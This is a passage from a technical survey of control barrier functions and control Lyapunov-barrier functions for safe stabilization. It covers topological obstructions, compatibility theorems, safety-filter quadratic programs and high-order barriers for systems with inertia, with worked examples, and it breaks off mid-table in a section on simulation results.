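To see why, imagine a ring of starting points around the pillar, each with its own copy of the drone, all following the same continuous controller. Copies that start close together stay close together over any fixed time, so the ring may stretch and bend but never breaks. An unbroken ring can stop encircling the pillar only by crossing it, and no copy enters the pillar, so the ring must always encircle it. But after long enough, all the copies are close to the goal, and the ring is too small to encircle the pillar. This is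 a contradiction, so the assumed controller cannot exist. In three dimensions, a closed surface around the obstacle takes the place of the ring.

In their own proof, they follow the paths that start on a large level set of W that encloses both the obstacle and the goal. Some of these paths pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right. Some starting point between the two groups must have a path that does neither, and that path never reaches the goal.

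The construction with a bowl and a hill fails in the same way. Braun and Kellett tried it on a system with two state variables that drifts to the origin by itself, with a rounded square obstacle about 1.6 units wide. When they centred the obstacle at (2, 2), paths that started beyond it on the diagonal ended at a saddle point of W, a level spot between the hill and the rising side of the bowl. This affects only a single line of starting points, and a real machine would almost never land exactly on it. But when they moved the obstacle to (2, 0), a small hollow in W behind the hill trapped paths from a whole region around the axis.

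Their peer-reviewed *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”* concludes that the examples in Romdlony and Jayawardhana's 2016 journal paper do not satisfy that paper's assumptions.

Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, show that a system with two or more state variables has no CLBF if its safe set is unbounded. W must be zero all along the boundary of the safe set and grow without bound far away, so the boundary must be bounded. An unbounded safe set has a bounded boundary only when the unsafe set is bounded, and Braun and Kellett had already excluded that case. In the cruise-control problem, the safe set is unbounded because the gap D can be arbitrarily large, so there is no CLBF even when the road ahead is clear enough for the chosen speed.

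The ring argument applies to every continuous controller, including one that comes from a quadratic program. When the obstacle is a pillar, the 2014 program must also fail to reach the goal from some starting points, and *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* works out where the machine can come to rest instead. The program still keeps the machine safe in such cases, because δ relaxes the requirement to make progress. The problem could not arise in the cruise-control study, because the unsafe set there is unbounded and has no far side.

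### Functions with a kink

One way out is to give up smoothness. Braun and Kellett propose functions with kinks, at which the slope depends on the direction of travel. Their example is a point that can move freely in the plane, with its goal at the origin and a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 0.5 centred at (0, 2). The function is

V = max{x₁² + x₂², 40 − 25(|x₁| + |x₂ − 2|)}.

The first part is the bowl, and the second is a pyramid-shaped hill over the obstacle. The two parts are equal directly behind the obstacle, at about (0, 3.19), so the point has to lower both at once to make V fall there. Moving towards the goal lowers the bowl part but raises the hill part, while moving sideways lowers the hill part. If the point moves half a unit towards the goal for each unit sideways, the bowl part initially falls by 3.2 and the hill part by 12.5 per unit of sideways movement. Moving left or right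 works equally well.

A round hill would not work because, at the corresponding point behind it, a small sideways step barely changes its height. Every direction that lowers the bowl part therefore raises the hill part, and the system gets stuck there. The pyramid's sharp ridge avoids this by forcing a choice of side.

The resulting controller is discontinuous because its commanded direction jumps from left to right across the axis. Near the axis, small measurement errors could make the command switch back and forth. The shape of the hill also has to suit the machine. In a second example with only one input, the same pyramid fails, and Braun and Kellett have to make it narrower. They leave open whether such a function exists for every system that can reach its goal safely.

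### When a goal and a barrier are compatible

Another approach keeps two smooth functions and looks for cases in which they do not conflict. A CLF and a CBF are compatible at a state if a single input satisfies both conditions, with no slack for the goal. They are strictly compatible if some input satisfies both with a margin. *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* notes that earlier methods typically checked the two functions separately, so they did not show that one input within the machine's limits could satisfy both.

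For a control-affine system with unlimited inputs, the two conditions can conflict only where they pull the input in exactly opposite directions. For the drone with its goal on the far side of the pillar, these are the points directly behind the pillar as seen from the goal. Everywhere else, a fast enough sideways movement satisfies both conditions. Directly behind the pillar, whether both can be satisfied depends on how much progress the goal condition requires. At 2 m from the centre, the barrier lets V fall at a rate of up to 7.5, so a less demanding goal condition could be met. At the pillar's surface, the barrier does not let V fall at all, so no goal condition that requires V to fall can be met.

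Mestres and Cortés prove that no strictly compatible pair exists if any separate piece of the unsafe set is bounded. If such a pair existed, we could blend the acceptable inputs into a smooth controller that reaches the goal safely from everywhere, which the ring argument rules out.

Conflict can also arise without obstacles. In one of their examples, the state is a point in the plane, and the input can only move it straight towards or away from the origin. The system can reach the origin from everywhere, and it can stay in its safe set by not moving. But at the point (0, 5), the boundary of the safe set curves away from the line to the origin, so a step in either direction along that line leaves the set. The system therefore cannot reach its goal from there while staying safe.

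A compatible CLF and barrier exist if the safe set is bounded and some continuous controller, with no infinitely steep changes, reaches the goal safely from everywhere in the set. In the proof, a Lyapunov function for the system under that controller serves as the CLF, the safe set supplies the barrier, and the controller's input satisfies both conditions. This gives a designer reason to search for a pair, but it assumes the controller that the designer is trying to find.

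Mestres and Cortés also give a condition that would be easier to check. If the safe set is bounded, one controller pushes the system inwards everywhere on the boundary, and another reaches the goal from everywhere in the set, possibly by an unsafe route, they conclude that a strictly compatible pair and a CLBF both exist. This theorem is too strong as printed and needs at least one further assumption. Consider a drone in a round, fenced field with a pillar in it. One controller can push the drone away from the fence and the pillar, and another can fly it straight to the goal, so all the assumptions hold. But the pillar is a bounded piece of the unsafe set, so by their own earlier result no strictly compatible pair exists.

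The two methods of 2014 are closely related. Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025), in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability*, prove that a strictly compatible pair of functions exists exactly when a single smooth Lyapunov function certifies both safety and arrival at the goal. Keeping the functions separate therefore does not extend the joint guarantee to any more systems. The practical advantage of the quadratic program is that it still works when the joint guarantee is unavailable. Researchers have continued to study single functions for the cases where they exist, and *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) checks them with limits on the input.

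### Computing the function from an equation

Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, solve a partial differential equation to obtain a merged function, which may have kinks. They start from an optimal-control problem that assigns a penalty η(x, u) to each moment of a trajectory to the goal. The penalty is zero only at rest at the goal and grows without bound near the unsafe set. V(x) is the lowest total penalty of a trajectory from x, and it is finite exactly at the states from which some input signal leads safely to the goal.

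An infinite V is awkward to compute with, so they compress it to a function W between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is W = 1 − e^(−V), which is 0 at the goal and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which safe arrival is possible. W satisfies a version of Zubov's equation, which was originally a tool for finding all the states from which a system without inputs settles at its goal:

min over u of [Ẇ + (1 − W)η(x, u)] = 0.

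A case with one state variable can be solved by hand. Let ẋ = u, let the safe states be those between −1 and 1, let the goal be 0, and let η = (x² + u²)/(1 − x²). Then W = x² is the solution. Its rate of change is Ẇ = 2xu, so the bracket becomes 2xu + x² + u² = (x + u)². Its minimum is zero, reached at the best input, u = −x. The uncompressed cost is V = −ln(1 − x²), twice the barrier Lyapunov function that Tee, Ge and Tay used to keep a position between the same limits.

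W may have kinks, so the topological argument does not rule it out, and the controllers derived from it may be discontinuous. W also covers the largest possible set of starting states, whereas a function designed by hand may cover only part of it. The theory still assumes that a CLF and the barrier, both allowed to have kinks, are compatible near the boundary of the safe set. Meng and Liu do not know whether this assumption is necessary. They prove their results without computing a controller for a particular machine, and suggest neural networks that already solve similar equations as the likely way to compute one.

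## The condition in use today and the filter built on it, 2015 to 2019

The quadratic program of 2014 used B, a function that becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. A year later, Xu and colleagues wrote the safety condition in terms of h itself, which let the theory also cover cases where a disturbance pushes the system out of the set. This version of the condition had become standard by 2019.

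### Why h replaced B

In their 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues give a practical reason for the change: unbounded values can cause trouble for a controller that runs in real time on an embedded computer. When the drone is one millimetre from the pillar's surface, h is 0.002 and B = 1/h is 500. The slope of B, which the program needs as a coefficient, is about 500,000 per metre.

B also causes problems once the system crosses the boundary. The logarithmic barrier −log(h/(1 + h)) is undefined when h is between −1 and 0, and 1/h jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity as h crosses zero. A gust of wind or a sensor error can easily push a real machine slightly across the boundary, where h is still well defined and takes a small negative value. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues prefer h for this reason, though they say B suits some applications better.

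In the 2015 paper, h was called a zeroing barrier function because it is zero at the boundary. By 2019, "control barrier function" on its own meant this form.

### The definition and the safety theorem

Let D be a set of states that contains the safe set C, ideally with some room around it. A continuously differentiable function h is a CBF on D if there is an extended class K function α such that, at every x in D,

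sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The supremum (sup) is the highest value of ḣ that the permitted inputs can reach or come arbitrarily close to. For the usual input sets, the condition means that at least one permitted input gives ḣ ≥ −α(h).

The safety theorem has four hypotheses:

- f and g vary with the state without jumps or infinitely steep changes
- h is a CBF on D
- the gradient of h is not zero at any point where h = 0
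- the controller always picks an action with ḣ ≥ −α(h), and its output also varies without jumps or infinitely steep changes.

Then C is forward invariant for as long as the system's path exists.

To prove this, we use the fact that α(h) = α(0) = 0 at the boundary, so ḣ ≥ 0 there. The result then follows from Nagumo's theorem, which can be applied in this form because the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary.

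If D extends beyond C on all sides, a different proof works without the gradient hypothesis. Suppose a path leaves C. Just afterwards, it is still in D and h is negative, so ḣ ≥ −α(h) > 0. But then h has been rising since it was zero, so it cannot be negative. Konda and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the comparison lemma, and they allow a wider class of functions in place of α.

The point from Prajna's thesis that leaves its set at constant speed shows that at least one of the two safeguards is necessary. Konda and colleagues write this example as ẋ = −1 with h = x³, so ḣ = −3x² = −3h^(2/3) inside the set. The condition therefore holds throughout C with α(r) = 3r^(2/3), extended to negative r with a minus sign, but the point still leaves. The first proof fails because the gradient of h is zero at x = 0, and the second fails because h keeps falling just outside the set, where the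 condition requires it to rise.

Definitions still differ on how large D must be. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) and *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) impose the condition only on C, and de Sa and Ames also make the gradient condition part of the definition. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* imposes the condition on the whole state space. An engineer who combines a result from one paper with an h from another should check which D each paper uses, because the condition applies outside C only when D is larger than C.

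### Getting back into the set

When h is negative, α(h) is negative too, so the condition forces h to rise. Xu and colleagues express this with a Lyapunov function that has the whole safe set as its goal:

V = −h outside C, and V = 0 inside.

Outside the set C, V is positive and V̇ = −ḣ ≤ α(h) < 0. The set therefore attracts nearby states and also keeps states that start inside it from leaving. Control theorists call such a set asymptotically stable.

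Suppose the pillar's radius is 0.8 m, and the 1 m in the definition of h includes a 0.2 m safety margin. A gust pushes the drone to 0.9 m from the centre, where h = −0.19. With α(h) = h, the drone has to move outwards at 0.11 m/s or more over the ground. The comparison lemma gives h ≥ −0.19e^(−t), so after three seconds the drone is within 5 mm of the 1 m line. The condition guarantees that the drone gets as close to the line as one likes, but not that it ever crosses it.

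A forward invariant set need not attract trajectories that start outside it. Konda and colleagues give the example ẋ = x with h = x. Trajectories that start at or above zero never go below it, and h satisfies the condition on C. But a trajectory that starts at −0.001 goes to minus infinity, so no extended class K function satisfies the condition outside C.

The 2019 survey states the return property without restricting C. Xu and colleagues were more careful and assumed either that C is compact (closed and bounded) or that every path exists for all time. The second alternative is not enough. Consider

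ẋ₁ = 0, ẋ₂ = 1, with h = −x₁e^(−x₂).

The safe set is x₁ ≤ 0, every solution exists for all time, the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, and ḣ = −h at every state. All the conditions hold with α(r) = r. But a point that starts at x₁ = 1 always stays one unit away from the safe set. Its h rises towards zero only because h flattens out as x₂ grows.

Konda and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, outside C, −h lie between two class K functions of the distance to C. Then h can approach zero only if the distance does. This requirement already holds when the region just outside C is compact, so it matters mainly for sets like the one in cruise control, where the gap between the cars can be arbitrarily large. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) also replaces compactness with class K functions.

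### Disturbances

Because the set attracts nearby states, it can absorb some error in the model. Xu and colleagues give two results, both adapted from Lyapunov theory. In the first, the disturbance shrinks to zero as the state approaches C from outside. If it is small enough, C remains invariant and attractive. In the second, the disturbance persists but stays below some bound. The system may then leave C, but it settles into a slightly larger set

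h ≥ −γ(size of the disturbance),

where γ is a class K function. A steady wind that the model leaves out belongs to the second kind.

These general results promise only that suitable bounds exist. For actual numbers, Xu and colleagues return to the cruise-control example, with h = D − 1.8v and α(h) = κh, and add a road slope that the controller doesn't know about. On a downhill slope of angle θ, gravity adds about 9.81θ to the car's acceleration, which lowers ḣ by 1.8 × 9.81θ. The car can then end up short of the required gap by at most

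1.8 × 9.81θ/κ.

On a road that drops 5 m in every 100 m, the shortfall is 0.88 m if κ = 1, 4.4 m if κ = 0.2, and 0.18 m if κ = 5. At 20 m/s the required gap is 36 m, so the shortfall for κ = 1 is about 2.5% of the gap.

This is the same kind of bound as the one for the humanoid's joint speeds. The shortfall depends only on α at negative values of h, so a steeper α there makes the set more robust without changing how fast the system can approach the boundary from inside. That speed depends only on α at positive values, where a steep α lets the system approach too fast, as found earlier. A designer can therefore use a gentle slope inside the set and a steep one outside, for example α(r) = 0.5r for r ≥ 0 and α(r) = 5r for r < 0. The steep slope requires a harder correction once the system is outside, which the actuators may not be able to deliver.

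### How fast the system may approach the boundary

With α(h) = γh, the lower bound on h shrinks exponentially, like e^(−γt), whereas under the 2014 condition with B = 1/h it shrinks only like 1/√t. For the logarithmic barrier, the 2017 paper derives

h(t) ≥ 1/(exp(√(2γt + log²((h(0) + 1)/h(0)))) − 1),

which shrinks faster than 1/√t but more slowly than an exponential. Starting from h = 3 with γ = 1, the three conditions guarantee the following values.

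| Time (s) | ḣ ≥ −h | Ḃ ≤ 1/B, logarithmic B | Ḃ ≤ 1/B, B = 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.00014 | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 0.0000007 | 0.07 |

Today's condition gives the strongest bound on h of the three after one second and the weakest from ten seconds onwards. All three keep h positive forever, so they provide the same safety guarantee. The weaker long-run bound helps a machine that has to work close to a limit, but it leaves less room for error.

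It also lets more functions pass the test. Take the system ẋ = −x on the interval from 0 to 1, with h = x(1 − x). Every path moves towards 0 and never gets there, so the interval is invariant. Here

ḣ = −x + 2x² = −h + x² ≥ −h,

so h passes today's test with α(r) = r. The inequality even holds for every x on the line, so points outside the interval return to it.

The 2014 test with B = 1/h requires Ḃ ≤ α₃(h) for some class K function α₃. But

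Ḃ = (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)²),

which grows like 1/x near x = 0, while α₃(h) has to shrink to zero there. No choice of α₃ can fix this. At x = 0.01, the special case ḣ ≥ −γh³ would already need γ to be about 10,000.

This failure comes from the simple choice of B that an engineer would try first, and the 2014 definition as a whole does not exclude the system. The function B = log(1 + log(1 + 1/h)) also becomes infinite at the boundary, but so slowly that Ḃ ≤ 1/(1 + log(1 + 1/h)). The right-hand side is a class K function of h, so this B satisfies the definition.

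### If a set can be kept safe, does h pass the test?

Given a CBF, the safety theorem implies that the set is invariant. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse for compact sets. If the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary and some controller keeps C invariant, then h satisfies the CBF condition on C for some α.

To prove this, let m(r) be the lowest value of ḣ under that controller among the safe states with h ≤ r. This value is finite because C is compact, and m(0) ≥ 0 by Nagumo's theorem. As r grows, the minimum is taken over more states, so −m(r) never decreases. It is also continuous at r = 0 because ḣ is continuous. Some class K function α therefore satisfies α(r) ≥ −m(r) for every r ≥ 0, which gives ḣ ≥ −α(h).

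For the earlier system ẋ = −(x − 0.5), with h = 1 − x², the curve −m(r) is −1 at r = 0, rises to 0 at r = 0.75, and stays at 0.125 from r = 0.94 onward. The line α(r) = r/7 lies above this curve, so h satisfies today's condition, although it failed the 2007 one.

The survey concludes that CBFs provide "the strongest possible conditions for safety", since they are both necessary and sufficient. This is correct about the existence of a suitable α, but the proof constructs α from a safe controller that is already known. A designer usually fixes α in advance, and a safe system can fail the condition if α is chosen badly. The system in the last example fails it with α(r) = r/10 instead of r/7. The converse also applies only on C, so it does not guarantee that the system returns to C from outside.

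Most designers use α(h) = κh, as does *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*. A theorem by Konda and colleagues suggests that they lose little by doing so. If h is twice continuously differentiable, the states with −δ ≤ h ≤ δ form a compact set for every δ, and the gradient does not vanish on the boundary, then an invariant set has a comparison function that is nowhere infinitely steep. On a compact set, h has a limited range, so κh lies above such a function if κ is large enough.

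### Safe sets without bounds

For unbounded sets, the converse can fail, as it does for the 2017 example with the parabola. Mestres and Cortés ask whether such a failure is the fault of the set or only of the chosen h. Their example is

ẋ = xy + 1, ẏ = −y + u,

with the safe set x ≥ 0. On the boundary ẋ = 1, so the system is safe whatever the input does. The obvious choice h = x fails, because at any fixed x > 0 the rate xy + 1 can be as negative as one likes if y is negative enough. But h = xe^y describes the same set, and with u = 0 its rate of change is e^y, which is always positive. For unbounded sets, then, one function may pass where another fails.

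They then prove that a CBF exists under any of several conditions. One is that some controller keeps each path that starts inside the set at a positive distance from the boundary, measured by h. Another is that polynomials in the system's speed bound the gradient of h and the gradient of the squared speed. The proof multiplies a bounded version of h by e^(−speed²), which shrinks so fast far from the origin that the rate of change can no longer fall to minus infinity.

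The 2017 system meets this second condition, so its safe set does have a CBF, though not the obvious one. Mestres and Cortés say the condition covers polynomial systems with polynomial controllers and safe sets, but that description is too broad. In their example with u = 0, the speed is 1 at every point (x, 0), but the gradient of the squared speed there is 2x, which no polynomial in the speed can bound.

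Whether every safe set has a CBF is open, according to Mestres and Cortés. They offer ẋ = eˣ sin x as a case that their theorem does not cover, with h = eˣ sin x. The safe set is an endless row of separate intervals, and the paths approach the ends of these intervals ever more abruptly as x grows. A CBF does exist here, though. With h = e^(−2x) sin x,

ḣ = e^(−x) sin x (cos x − 2 sin x) ≥ −3e^(−x) sin x ≥ −3√h

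at every safe state, so α(r) = 3√r works. The example shows a limit of their theorem but gives no reason to think that some safe sets lack a CBF.

Their more general remedy lets α depend on the distance from the origin as well as on h. An extended CBF satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h, ‖x‖), where α grows with both arguments. In the first example, h = x now satisfies this condition with α(r, s) = rs. They prove that for any safe set, bounded or not, every h with a non-zero gradient on the boundary is an extended CBF. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this version because it suits unbounded sets better.

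### The weakest condition that still works

The minimal condition of Konda and colleagues, ḣ ≥ −μ(h), replaces α with a function μ that may be positive when h is just below zero, so h can keep falling once it is negative. In that case the test is whether the integral of 1/μ(w) from −ε to 0 is infinite. This integral is the time that a comparison quantity, falling as fast as the condition allows, takes to get from 0 to −ε, so if the integral is infinite, the quantity stays at zero.

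For ẋ = x with h = x, one can take μ(w) = −w. The integral of 1/|w| up to zero is infinite, so x ≥ 0 is invariant by the test. For ẋ = −1 with h = x³, the condition holds with μ(w) = 3|w|^(2/3). The integral of 1/μ(w) from −ε to zero is then ε^(1/3), which equals the time in seconds the point takes to move from x = 0 to x = −ε^(1/3), where h = −ε.

This version also handles sets with corners. The function h = x₁x₂ is nonnegative in two opposite quarters of the plane, which touch at the origin, and its gradient is zero there. For the system

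ẋ₁ = −ax₁ + bx₂, ẋ₂ = cx₁ − dx₂,

with nonnegative constants, ḣ = −(a + d)h + bx₂² + cx₁² ≥ −(a + d)h. The set is therefore invariant, although the simple form of Nagumo's theorem does not apply.

### Sets that a system can keep only by standing still

When designing a controller, it helps if the condition holds with a margin. De Sa and Ames call h a strict CBF if, at every safe state, some input gives ḣ > −α(h). They prove that a control-affine system with a strict CBF and no limits on its inputs has a smooth controller that always satisfies the condition. As in Artstein's theorem, the proof blends inputs that work on neighbouring patches of the state space. If the CBF is not strict, there may be no continuous controller that satisfies the condition.

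Some simple systems have no strict CBF for simple sets. A standard test case in control theory has three state variables and two inputs:

ẋ₁ = u₁, ẋ₂ = u₂, ẋ₃ = x₂u₁ − x₁u₂.

The system can stay in any set by standing still. Let the safe set be the ball of radius 1 around the origin, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² − x₃². At the top of the ball, (0, 0, 1), no input can change x₃ directly, so ḣ = 0 for every input and the condition holds only with equality. Just above the top the condition fails, because h is negative and no input makes it rise. The system can still get back into the ball by an indirect manoeuvre, but a filter that requires h to rise at every moment would have no acceptable action.

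The topological argument that de Sa and Ames use shows that no other h for the ball would help. A continuous controller that pushes the state inwards everywhere on the surface must leave it at rest at some point inside. This is still true if we add a small enough vertical velocity to the system, because the state is still pushed inwards at the surface. At the new resting point, the controller must produce an equal and opposite vertical velocity. But the system cannot move purely vertically, because ẋ₁ = ẋ₂ = 0 means that both inputs are zero, and then ẋ₃ is zero as well.

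### The safety filter

If k(x) is the action that the nominal policy proposes, the filter in the 2019 survey solves

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is the 2014 quadratic program without the Lyapunov function. The task now enters only through k(x), so the filter needs no formula for the goal.

With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has a simple formula. Let

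s = L_f h + L_g h k + α(h)

be the margin by which the proposal satisfies the condition. If s ≥ 0, the filter passes the proposal unchanged. If s < 0, the filter has to add a change v with L_g h v ≥ |s|. The product L_g h v is at most ‖L_g h‖ times ‖v‖, and it reaches this value only if v points in the direction of L_g h. The shortest sufficient change therefore points in that direction and has length |s|/‖L_g h‖. Both cases fit into one formula:

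u = k + (max(0, −s)/‖L_g h‖²)(L_g h)ᵀ,

where the superscript T turns the row L_g h into a column. Xu and colleagues derived the special case k = 0, in which the filter looks for the smallest safe input. They also allow other quadratic costs, so a designer can make it more expensive to change one motor's command than another's.

As an example, suppose a robot in the plane controls its velocity directly, so ẋ = u. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at the origin, and h = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The robot is at (2, 0), where h = 3, L_f h = 0 and L_g h = (4, 0). The policy proposes the velocity (−2, 1), which points mostly towards the obstacle and partly to one side.

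With α(h) = h, the proposal gives ḣ = 4 × (−2) = −8, but the lowest acceptable value is −3, so s = −5. The correction is (5/16) × (4, 0) = (1.25, 0), and the robot moves with velocity

(−2, 1) + (1.25, 0) = (−0.75, 1).

The filter has slowed the robot's approach without changing its sideways motion. Under the 2007 condition, s would be −8 and the correction would be (2, 0), so the robot would move with velocity (0, 1).

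### What changing α does

The table shows how the filter affects the same robot when α(h) = κh, for several slopes κ. The middle column gives the distance from the centre at which the filter first slows a robot heading straight for the obstacle at 2 m/s.

| κ | Filter first intervenes at (m) | Velocity at (2, 0) after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.0 | (−0.075, 1) |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | (−0.375, 1) |
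| 1 | 4.2 | (−0.75, 1) |
| 2 | 2.4 | (−1.5, 1) |
| 5 | 1.5 | (−2, 1) |

The filter reduces to the 2007 condition as κ approaches zero, and behaves more like a controller that acts only at the boundary as κ grows. Any κ is safe in this model because the robot can change its velocity instantly.

The result also depends on which h describes the safe set. The distance to the obstacle's surface, h = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 1, describes the same set as before. At (2, 0) it equals 1 and its gradient is (1, 0), so with α(h) = h as before, the filtered velocity is (−1, 1) instead of (−0.75, 1), and the robot approaches a third faster. The filter is minimally invasive, as the survey calls it, only relative to the chosen h and α. A filter can solve its quadratic program exactly and still override a policy far more often than safety requires.

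### When the filter's output is continuous

The safety theorem requires a controller whose output has no jumps or infinitely steep changes. Xu and colleagues prove that the filter meets this requirement if f, g, α, the gradient of h and the nominal action all have the same property, and if L_g h is nonzero throughout D. This follows from the filter's formula because max(0, −s) has a corner but no jump, and the divisor ‖L_g h‖² stays away from zero near any given state.

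Where L_g h comes close to zero, the corrections can become very large. In the earlier example with

ẋ₁ = −(x₁ − 0.5), ẋ₂ = u, and h = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

the input has no effect on h along the line x₂ = 0. With α(r) = r/7, h passes the test on that line. With α(r) = r/10 it fails, and the filter's behaviour nearby gives a warning. If the policy proposes u = 0, the filter changes this to an input of magnitude 1.6 at (0.25, 0.01) and 15.6 at (0.25, 0.001), and at (0.25, 0) it has no solution. Sudden large corrections of this kind are a sign that α is too strict for the chosen h.

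The formula no longer applies once the program includes limits on the input, a case the 2017 paper left open. Konda and colleagues later proved a weaker result for that case. The filter's output is continuous if the permitted inputs are bounded, the nominal action is continuous, and at every state some input strictly satisfies all the constraints. The output's slope may still be unbounded, so the system might have several possible paths from one state. Their safety theorem still holds in that case, provided that the condition also holds just outside the set.

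## When the guarantee holds: input limits, inertia and sampling

The safety theorem applies only if h is a CBF, and an engineer has to show this for each machine. At every state in the safe set, some input that the hardware can deliver must satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h). If the machine reaches a state with no such input, the filter's quadratic program has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds. Kim argues that robotics work often omits this check.

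### Candidate functions and valid ones

Kim calls a differentiable function h a candidate CBF if every state with h ≥ 0 satisfies the safety rules at that moment. For a disc-shaped obstacle of radius R, the squared distance to its centre minus R² is a candidate. The candidate becomes a valid CBF once someone shows that an acceptable input exists throughout the claimed safe set, given the machine's true dynamics and input limits.

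A paper that skips this step assumes what it sets out to prove. Kim illustrates this circular reasoning with a deliberately empty theorem, which states that if some controller keeps the system in C forever, then C is forward invariant under that controller. In Kim's extreme example, a vehicle touching a wall is moving into it at the speed of light and can change its speed by at most 1 m/s². Its distance p from the wall is zero, so it is in the set p ≥ 0 and, under the assumption, it counts as "safe".

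Kim's criticism seems justified when applied to how people use the theory. The theory itself is sound, since the modern definition already refers to the permitted inputs and Kim agrees that the theorem is correct. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes a suitable input exists, and includes this condition in its definition of a valid CBF. Methods for constructing valid functions exist, but they take work, and *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still describes verifying a CBF as "notoriously challenging", especially when input limits are tight. Freire and Nicotra (2024), in *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions*, report that many practitioners take the original constraint as a candidate and tune α case by case. This can work well, but it may leave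 the filter without a solution at some states.

### Systems that are safe when they stand still

Kim calls a system passively safe if it stays in its safe set when the input is zero. The drone in still air is an example, because it can hover wherever it is. Another is a robot arm modeled with joint velocities as inputs, where a faster controller drives the motors. Neither modeled system moves when the input is zero, so a filter can always keep it safe by setting the input to zero.

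Kim simulated two such systems in a 10 m square with ten round obstacles, using 100 random trials per setting. With a CBF filter, a disc-shaped robot that controlled its velocity directly never collided, whatever the slope of α, and neither did a three-jointed arm. But they also never collided under a naive rule that only required the next predicted position to be free of obstacles. Tests on passively safe models therefore provide little evidence about whether a CBF was needed.

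Kim mainly criticizes papers that state their theory for all control-affine systems, choose a distance-based candidate, and then test it only on a model of this kind. The result may not hold for a robot with inertia, which is probably why the humanoid filter of Zhang and colleagues became less safe with a steep α. Passive safety is also lost when obstacles move, because h can then fall while the robot stands still, and the robot has to be fast enough to get away.

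### A vehicle in front of a wall

Suppose a vehicle is p metres from a wall and has velocity v, which is negative when it approaches. The input is its acceleration:

ṗ = v, v̇ = u, with |u| ≤ 1 m/s².

At p = 10 and v = −5, the candidate h = p is well above zero, but the vehicle needs v²/2 = 12.5 m to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall after 2.8 seconds at 2.2 m/s.

Checking the CBF condition does not reveal the danger in advance either. Since ḣ = v does not depend directly on the input, the condition with α(h) = h is −5 ≥ −10 whatever the input. A filter would therefore even let the vehicle accelerate towards the wall. By the time the condition fails, no input can restore it.

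The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h before the input appears. Here it is two, because ḧ = u. For a constraint on the position of a machine whose inputs are forces or torques, the relative degree is at least two, because these inputs affect the position only by changing the velocity.

### High-order control barrier functions

High-order CBFs deal with this by using the barrier condition more than once. Nguyen and Sreenath developed a version with linear functions, called exponential CBFs, and Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, extended it to other differentiable class K functions. For relative degree two, one defines

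ψ = ḣ + α₁(h)

and requires ψ̇ ≥ −α₂(ψ), which contains the input. If ψ starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it there. But ψ ≥ 0 means that ḣ ≥ −α₁(h), which in turn keeps h from becoming negative. The guarantee covers states where h and ψ are both nonnegative, and a higher relative degree adds more functions to the chain.

If α₁ and α₂ both have slope 1, the vehicle has ψ = v + p, and the condition becomes

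u ≥ −2v − p.

At p = 10 and v = −5, ψ is 5 and the right-hand side is zero. The state therefore seems to be in the safe set and coasting is allowed, even though a crash is already certain.

Now suppose the policy keeps heading for the wall and the filter applies just enough braking to satisfy the condition. The vehicle then follows p̈ + 2ṗ + p = 0, with the solution

p = (10 + 5t)e^(−t).

Without a braking limit, the vehicle would never reach the wall. But the braking this requires is 5te^(−t), which exceeds the limit of 1 after about 0.26 seconds and would peak at 1.84 after one second. Once the required braking exceeds the limit, the program has no solution. If the vehicle brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at 2.5 m/s, slightly faster than if it had braked fully from the start.

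Xiao and Belta suggest multiplying the class K functions by small constants to avoid such conflicts. If both functions have slope k, the braking required within the certified set never exceeds k times the speed. For speeds up to 5 m/s, k = 0.2 is low enough to keep this within the vehicle's braking limit. However, a vehicle driving at 5 m/s must then be at least 25 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance. At 1 m/s it must be at least 5 m away, although it could stop in half a metre.

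A nonlinear α₁ avoids this waste. With α₁(r) = √(2r), ψ becomes v + √(2p), which is nonnegative exactly when the vehicle can still stop. Full braking always keeps ψ from falling. The failure at k = 1 therefore came from the choice of α₁, not from the high-order method itself. However, the square root is infinitely steep at zero, so it does not meet Xiao and Belta's requirement that α₁ be differentiable.

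The relative degree can also vary from state to state. If the same vehicle must stay between p = −1 and p = 1 on a track, with h = 1 − p², then ḧ = −2v² − 2pu, so the input has no effect on ḧ at the centre of the track. With slopes of 1, the condition there becomes 1 − 2v² ≥ 0, which fails at any speed above 0.71 m/s, however powerful the motor. *Constructive Safety-Critical Control* (Cohen, Cosner and Ames, 2024) describes this kind of failure as a limitation of high-order CBFs.

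Kim's simulations show how much the slopes matter for a robot with inertia. The robot could accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and had to cross the same field of obstacles. Under the naive rule, now looking two steps ahead, it collided in 87% to 93% of trials. With high-order CBFs, the collision rate depended on the slope k and on the robot's top speed:

| Slope k | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
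|---|---|---|---|---|---|
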